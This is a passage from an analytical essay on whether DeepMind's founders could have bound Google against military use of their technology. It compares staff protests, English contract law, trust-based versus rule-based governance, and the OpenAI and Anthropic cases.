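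Liguori spoke publicly in breach of a contract clause that barred her from ever criticising the company. Other employees checked their contracts and found similar clauses. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and Steinhorn reports that Google is looking at amending the contracts. This assurance is the clearest concession any of these protests has won. It helps former staff warn the public about military work, but they have only an executive's word until Google amends the contracts, and people still employed at DeepMind have no such assurance.

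### Why the Maven protest worked and these did not

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse. The table compares that protest with the two later letters, using approximate workforce figures.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | DeepMind letter, 2024 | Letter to Pichai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Nearly 200 | More than 600 |
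| Share of workforce | About 5% of Google's parent, Alphabet | About 5% of Google DeepMind | Under 0.5% of Alphabet |
| Aim | End one contract | End all military access to DeepMind's technology | Oppose a new agreement |
| Possible penalty for agreeing | None known | Breach of the Nimbus contract | Retaliation by the Pentagon |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | No action after three months | Google kept the agreement |

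The difference is partly due to how many people signed. The 2026 letter had less than a sixth as many signatures as the Maven petition, in a company more than twice as large. But the share of DeepMind's staff who signed the 2024 letter was about the same as the share of Alphabet's staff who signed the Maven petition, and the 2024 letter still failed.

Former and current employees told Nolan that industry-wide layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. That is probably true of most Google engineers, who can't count on finding an equally good job, but it is less convincing for DeepMind, which according to Steinhorn has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers. When Dean decided to leave in August 2026 to start a company, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him. Turner was apparently right that a few people had a great deal of leverage,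 but their leverage only helps a protest if they use it. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence connects it with the Pentagon deal.

Competition has made the threat to resign less effective in another way. Of the leading AI laboratories, only Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, so a researcher who left Google on principle had few comparable places to go. The Pentagon could already buy from Google's competitors in 2018, because other companies could also analyse drone footage.

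Government pressure is one of the better explanations for the failure of the 2026 protest. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Nobody is known to have threatened Google like this over Maven. By 2026 its executives had to weigh angry employees against the possibility of similar treatment, which may have looked much more damaging. But this can't explain why Google ignored the DeepMind letter two years earlier.

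The secrecy of classified work probably matters more for future protests than it did for this one. Staff knew about the negotiations before Google signed, and they organised against them, but they can't easily find out now how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Opponents of Maven could point to a specific project and its use on drone footage, while opponents of the classified agreement may be able to point only to its general terms unless someone leaks an example.

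DeepMind's loss of its separate status helps explain why the 2024 letter failed. The signatories addressed their own leaders, who by then ran one division of Google and didn't control the cloud business. A separate DeepMind might at least have been able to withhold new models. But the loss of status can't be the main reason that the letter failed and the 2018 Maven protest succeeded, because the Maven protesters were mostly ordinary Google employees with no special promise or status to protect them.

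A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff have never had much direct power, and that their protests have succeeded by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". In 2018 Google could end the protests by not renewing one contract. By 2026 its leaders wanted defence work, its main competitors were doing it, and the customer had shown that it would punish a refusal. A few resignations and 600 signatures were not enough to outweigh these incentives.

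## Could the promises have been made binding?

Google's staff had to rely on pressure because none of them had a legal right to stop a sale to the Pentagon. The founders may have had such a right since 2014. English law offers several ways to create one, and a carefully drafted ban could probably have been legally binding. But it would have needed an enforcer whom Google could not dismiss and who still wanted to enforce it years later.

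### Who can enforce a promise made in a company sale

The governing law of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement and of the sale agreement is not public. English law is the best guess for the first, because DeepMind was an English company and Hodson reported that senior London barristers drew up the agreement. A different law may govern the sale agreement, because American buyers often insist on Delaware or California law.

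Under English law, a contract normally gives rights only to the people who made it, which in a company sale are the buyer and the selling shareholders. DeepMind's sellers included its founders and investors such as Thiel and Tallinn, although the investors may have bargained only for money. If Google promised the founders that it would not allow military use of DeepMind's technology, any founder could in principle sue.

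A founder who sued would have trouble showing a loss. Damages compensate a claimant for losses caused by the breach, and Legg loses no money when a defence ministry pays to use Gemini. The House of Lords dealt with a similar problem in *Beswick v Beswick* in 1967. Peter Beswick had transferred his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay Beswick's widow £5 a week after his death. The nephew paid her once and stopped. She couldn't sue in her own right because she wasn't a party to the contract, but she could sue as administrator of her husband's estate. The estate had lost almost nothing, so damages would have been trivial. The Lords therefore ordered the nephew to keep paying.

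A founder could ask for a similar order, an injunction telling Google to stop selling. English courts grant these fairly readily when someone has expressly promised not to do something. They are less willing to help a claimant who watched the breach for years without objecting, and DeepMind's founders have not publicly objected. Hassabis supports Google's defence work, and Legg still works for Google. Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024, and Microsoft has its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. If Google made a separate promise to each founder, Hassabis could give up his own right but not Suleyman's, though this would matter only if Suleyman wanted to enforce his.

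DeepMind itself might also have been a party to the contract, but that would have helped very little after January 2014. Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can dismiss a director by a simple majority vote, and Google's group held all the shares. A company that has been wronged normally has to bring the claim itself. The Act lets a shareholder sue on its behalf in some cases, but DeepMind's only shareholder belonged to the group it would have been suing. In 2017, DeepMind's leaders couldn't tell their staff whether the laboratory could take Google to court. It probably could, but only for as long as Google allowed it.

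An outsider would have been a better enforcer. Since the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, two companies can give an outsider the right to enforce a term of their contract if the contract identifies the outsider by name or as a member of a class. Once the outsider has accepted the term or relied on it, the companies generally can't change it without the outsider's consent, unless the contract lets them. DeepMind and Google could have named a university, a charity or the independent members of the ethics board. But lawyers routinely add a clause to commercial contracts that excludes the Act, and no account of the 2014 sale mentions a third party with a right to sue. Without one, neither DeepMind's employees nor the people an army might watch or bomb could enforce the ban.

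The founders could also have required a payment for each breach, such as a large donation to charity for every military contract. In 2014, Google's lawyers could have challenged such a payment as a penalty unrelated to any real loss. The Supreme Court relaxed the rule on penalties in 2015, when it upheld an agreement under which the seller of an advertising group forfeited part of the sale price by competing with the buyer.

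Even a good contract with an independent enforcer can fail. Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, sold itself to Unilever in 2000 under an agreement that created an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which allowed sales there to continue. The board sued, but a federal judge in New York refused to suspend the sale because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December and the sale stood. DeepMind's founders are not known to have obtained powers over military use as strong as those the board had over Ben & Jerry's social mission.

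### How solid was the "solid legal backing"?

The anonymous source who used this phrase to Hodson in 2019 may have meant only that the Review Agreement was a valid contract, which is easy to believe since senior barristers drafted it. Whether it would have worked against Google depends on who could sue under it, whether Google could replace the board's members, and what a court would have ordered, none of which Hodson reports.

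The strongest version of the agreement would have taken ownership of any AGI away from Google. For example, it could have transferred the rights to a separate company, with the board's members as its only directors, as soon as DeepMind created the AGI. Google would then have had to sue to get the AGI back. A weaker version would have left the rights with Google but obliged it to follow the board's decisions, so the board would have had to sue if Google refused. Hodson's report uses the word "control", which could describe either version.

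The founders' behaviour suggests that they didn't think the agreement was enough. They began looking for a new structure within two years of the sale and continued until 2021, at considerable expense. They may have done this partly because they wanted control over much more than a finished AGI, so their search is only moderate evidence that the agreement was weak. The agreement would not have helped anyone stop the Pentagon deal in 2026 unless Gemini counted as an AGI.

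It is also possible that somebody did try to enforce one of the two contracts. The public might not have heard about it, because companies often agree to settle disputes through private arbitration.

### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis told Mallaby, in a passage quoted by Turner, that he had first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless". "Trustless" is a computing term for a system that works even if its users don't trust one another. Hassabis no longer thinks better drafting was the answer. He later decided to put his energy into "creating real trust" with Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

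One of his reasons is that asking for a structure that works without trust shows the other side that you don't trust them, which damages the relationship you will need later. The founders did hire a specialist in commercial disputes while negotiating with their own parent company, and Google's executives probably didn't take that well. But people who get on well often sign contracts, partly because they know that someone else may be in charge in ten years. Page was the founders' main sympathiser when they sold DeepMind, but they later had to deal with Pichai.

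Hassabis also thinks a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis, as quoted in the longer essay Turner published under the name TurnTrout. DeepMind's experience supports him to some extent, since its ethics board is known to have met only once and two of its members then backed a competitor. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives, because the executive owns shares in the company and is friends with the people who want the deal. This is a good reply because it shows that relying on an executive's influence has the same weakness as relying on a board, though it doesn't show that a board would do better.

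His objection to rules fixed years in advance is harder to answer. Nobody in 2013 could have predicted what a general-purpose language model would be used for, and the founders would very likely have put some of the limits in the wrong places. A ban on all military purposes would also rule out medical work and cyber defence. A contract can let an independent body approve exceptions, but the founders would then have needed a trustworthy board after all, which brings back the problem of what a board does in a crisis.

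Suleyman came to a similar conclusion about these governance schemes, even though he had pushed hardest for them. He and Hassabis are estranged and he works for a competitor, so he has no obvious reason to defend Hassabis's choices. But he does have a reason to believe that good people inside large companies matter more than outside boards, since he has spent most of his career inside such companies. Mallaby also agrees with Hassabis, with qualifications, but his agreement is weaker evidence because he heard the argument at length from Hassabis.

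Turner points out that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Pichai had refused to let DeepMind go. He may have come to see its advantages because it was the only option he had left. His argument could still be right, but the timing is a reason to judge it by its results.

### The case for rules

The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch takes the other side in his 2026 essay *Trust is not Governance*. Trusting people means expecting them to behave well, while governance gives others a way to act if they don't. DeepMind's staff trusted Hassabis for years, and many had good reason to. But in April 2026 that trust gave them no way to delay the Pentagon deal, see its terms or appeal against it.

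Meredith Whittaker, who helped to organise the 2018 protests at Google and later became president of the messaging service Signal, says more specifically that nobody drafted principles of this kind as legal commitments that could survive commercial pressure. This is clearly true of Google's AI Principles, which Google alone wrote, published on a blog and rewrote when it wanted to. It is less clearly true of the 2014 promises. Google made those in order to buy DeepMind, and lawyers put at least one of them in writing. Their main weakness may have been that the people entitled to enforce them went to work for Google.

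Turner's own failed campaign led him to the same conclusion as Kirsch. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

In his 25-page proposal to Hassabis, he tried to create such a body inside Google. Google's chief scientist would have appointed it to advise on contracts, with two of its seven seats for the cloud business. Members would have stood aside from their own deals, and the body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have listed every time they did. They could also have dissolved it, after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found that Google had not yet fixed.

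Turner admits that the proposal would have made unethical deals harder without preventing them. It also required trusting the chief scientist to be reasonable for long enough to appoint the members. Turner had Jeff Dean in mind, but Dean left Google less than five months after the two had lunch to discuss the idea.

### What the Pentagon agreement shows about both views

The two views led people inside Google to different predictions about the Pentagon's demands before the result was known. By Turner's account, senior managers assured him in March 2026 that Google would not sign, relying on its leaders to share his concerns. Turner wrote a memo arguing that Google would probably give in unless somebody forced it not to. He cited its many government contracts, the antitrust pressure it faced, the vagueness of its rewritten AI Principles, and an occasion when it had voluntarily given immigration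 officers a student protester's details.

Turner rightly concludes that if Hassabis's influence over decisions were worth as much as he says, it would have achieved more. The Pentagon had given its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" terms, but Google signed on 27 April, more than ten weeks early, apparently without any binding limits.

That conclusion assumes that Hassabis wanted stronger limits. He had told staff in January that he was "very comfortable" with Google's defence work, so he may have had plenty of influence and seen no reason to use it against the deal. In that case the agreement is weak evidence of how much power his seat carried, but it does show a more basic problem with relying on a trusted person to keep a promise: the person may stop believing in it. The founders wanted a ban in 2013 partly to restrict what later managers of Google could do, and by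 2026 Hassabis was one of the people it needed to restrict.

Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm project is a reason to trust the company. Turner accepts it as evidence that Google's ethics review sometimes stops projects, and nobody had a contractual right to make Google withdraw. But reviewers could see that a drone swarm was a weapons project, whereas they will seldom see what the Pentagon does with Gemini on classified networks.

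The deal is a poor test of the case for rules, because Google had no rule that anyone was both able and willing to enforce. Google's two main competitors provide the best evidence of what happens when someone uses a formal power.

### OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI had the kind of board DeepMind's founders had hoped for. It governed a nonprofit, had a duty to humanity instead of investors, and no shareholder could dismiss it. On 17 November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

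This supports Hassabis's prediction that a board would fail in a crisis. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and computers, both of which were about to go to Microsoft. An independent DeepMind would have had the same weakness if it had rented its computers from Google. But OpenAI's directors had explained themselves very badly, and they were trying to remove a popular chief executive, which is much harder than refusing a customer. If DeepMind's board had turned down a military contract, many of its staff would probably have supported it.

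Anthropic had already sold its models to the Pentagon under contracts that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded early in 2026 that it drop those limits, Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

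The courts have so far disagreed about whether the Pentagon was entitled to do this. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge also blocked an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

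That ruling still stood in late November. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

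Anthropic's refusal shows that an AI company can hold to a limit on military use and survive, at least for several months. But the case is awkward for advocates of rules, because Anthropic's executives kept the limits by choice. Nobody could have sued the company for giving them up, since the Pentagon was the other party to the contract and wanted them gone. Hassabis thinks the right people at the table will make the same kind of choice. Turner treats Anthropic as proof that people sometimes stand firm, but thinks Google's conduct proves that society can't count on it, which seems a fair reading of only two cases.

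The appeals court's reasoning would not apply as easily to a company that had never supplied the Pentagon. Anthropic's models were already in use, and the judges worried that a supplier might interfere with them. If Google had kept the military from using DeepMind's technology from 2014 onwards, the Pentagon would have had no DeepMind systems to lose during an operation. The government could still have punished Google in other ways, since it is a large customer of Google's cloud business and was pursuing antitrust cases against the company.

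### Which of DeepMind's designs could have blocked a sale?

DeepMind's founders obtained or proposed several arrangements between 2013 and 2018. In the table's hypothetical case, a defence ministry wants to rent a model built with DeepMind's technology and use it for intelligence work and choosing targets.

| Design | Who could have stopped the sale | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
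| The 2014 ban | A founder, by suing, if the contract allowed it | The founders no longer object | Google gives up harmless military work as well |
| The ethics board's control of AGI | Nobody, until DeepMind built an AGI | No agreed test for AGI | Very little before then |
| The 3-3-3 board | Five of its nine directors | Alphabet still owns the company | Slower decisions and disputes over products |
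| The 2018 split, with a licence that excluded military use | The research body, by suing | It might never learn of the sale | Google might pay less, or refuse to sign |
| The global interest company | Its own directors, by saying no | It would start without DeepMind's code and patents | At least $5 billion, and the loss of Google's computers |

The global interest company had the strongest protection, because it would have had no owner to overrule its directors. It would also have been the most expensive option and the most financially vulnerable. A company that depended on donations and rented computers would have been much less able than Anthropic to withstand losing billions of dollars of business. The founders could have kept their own promise by leaving, but this would not have kept Google out of military work, because Google would still have had Google Brain and could have sold the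 Pentagon a model that contained nothing of DeepMind's.

The 3-3-3 board could have blocked a sale only if the company's articles had stopped Alphabet from replacing the directors. English law allows this up to a point. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), the House of Lords upheld articles that multiplied a director's votes whenever the other shareholders tried to remove him. DeepMind's founders could have asked for a special share with the same effect. But Alphabet would have been paying for a company whose board it could not change, and Porat seems unlikely to have agreed to that.

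A licence was probably the most realistic way to make a ban enforceable. The research body would have owned the technology, so selling it for an excluded purpose would have infringed its rights as well as broken a contract. It would also have had some money of its own to sue with. Google was willing to sign a term sheet for the split in 2018. It might have accepted a licence that excluded weapons, since it ruled them out in its AI Principles that June, soon after the deal collapsed. It was much less likely to accept the full 2014 ban, because it intended to keep working with armed forces in other areas.

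None of these designs would have worked unless the body with the right to stop military sales knew about them. According to Turner, even Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, its model played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A ban on all military sales is easier to police than a ban on certain military uses, because an outsider only has to find out who the customer is. This advantage of the crude 2014 wording partly makes up for the harmless work that such a ban rules out.

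The founders could also have made their promise to a government, whose officials would not work for Google. No competition authority examined the sale in 2014, because DeepMind earned too little to reach the usual thresholds for review. Since January 2022, buyers of many British AI companies have had to notify the government, which can attach legally binding conditions to the purchase on national security grounds. But a government is unlikely to use that power to keep useful technology from its own or an ally's armed forces.

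According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis called in July 2026 for a standards body within the US government to oversee the leading AI laboratories, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. This fits badly with his doubts about boards, but a public regulator's rules, unlike anything he could have negotiated with Google, would apply to every laboratory, so a company that obeyed them would not lose business to a competitor that had made no promise. However, the regulator would be part of the same government that punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use.
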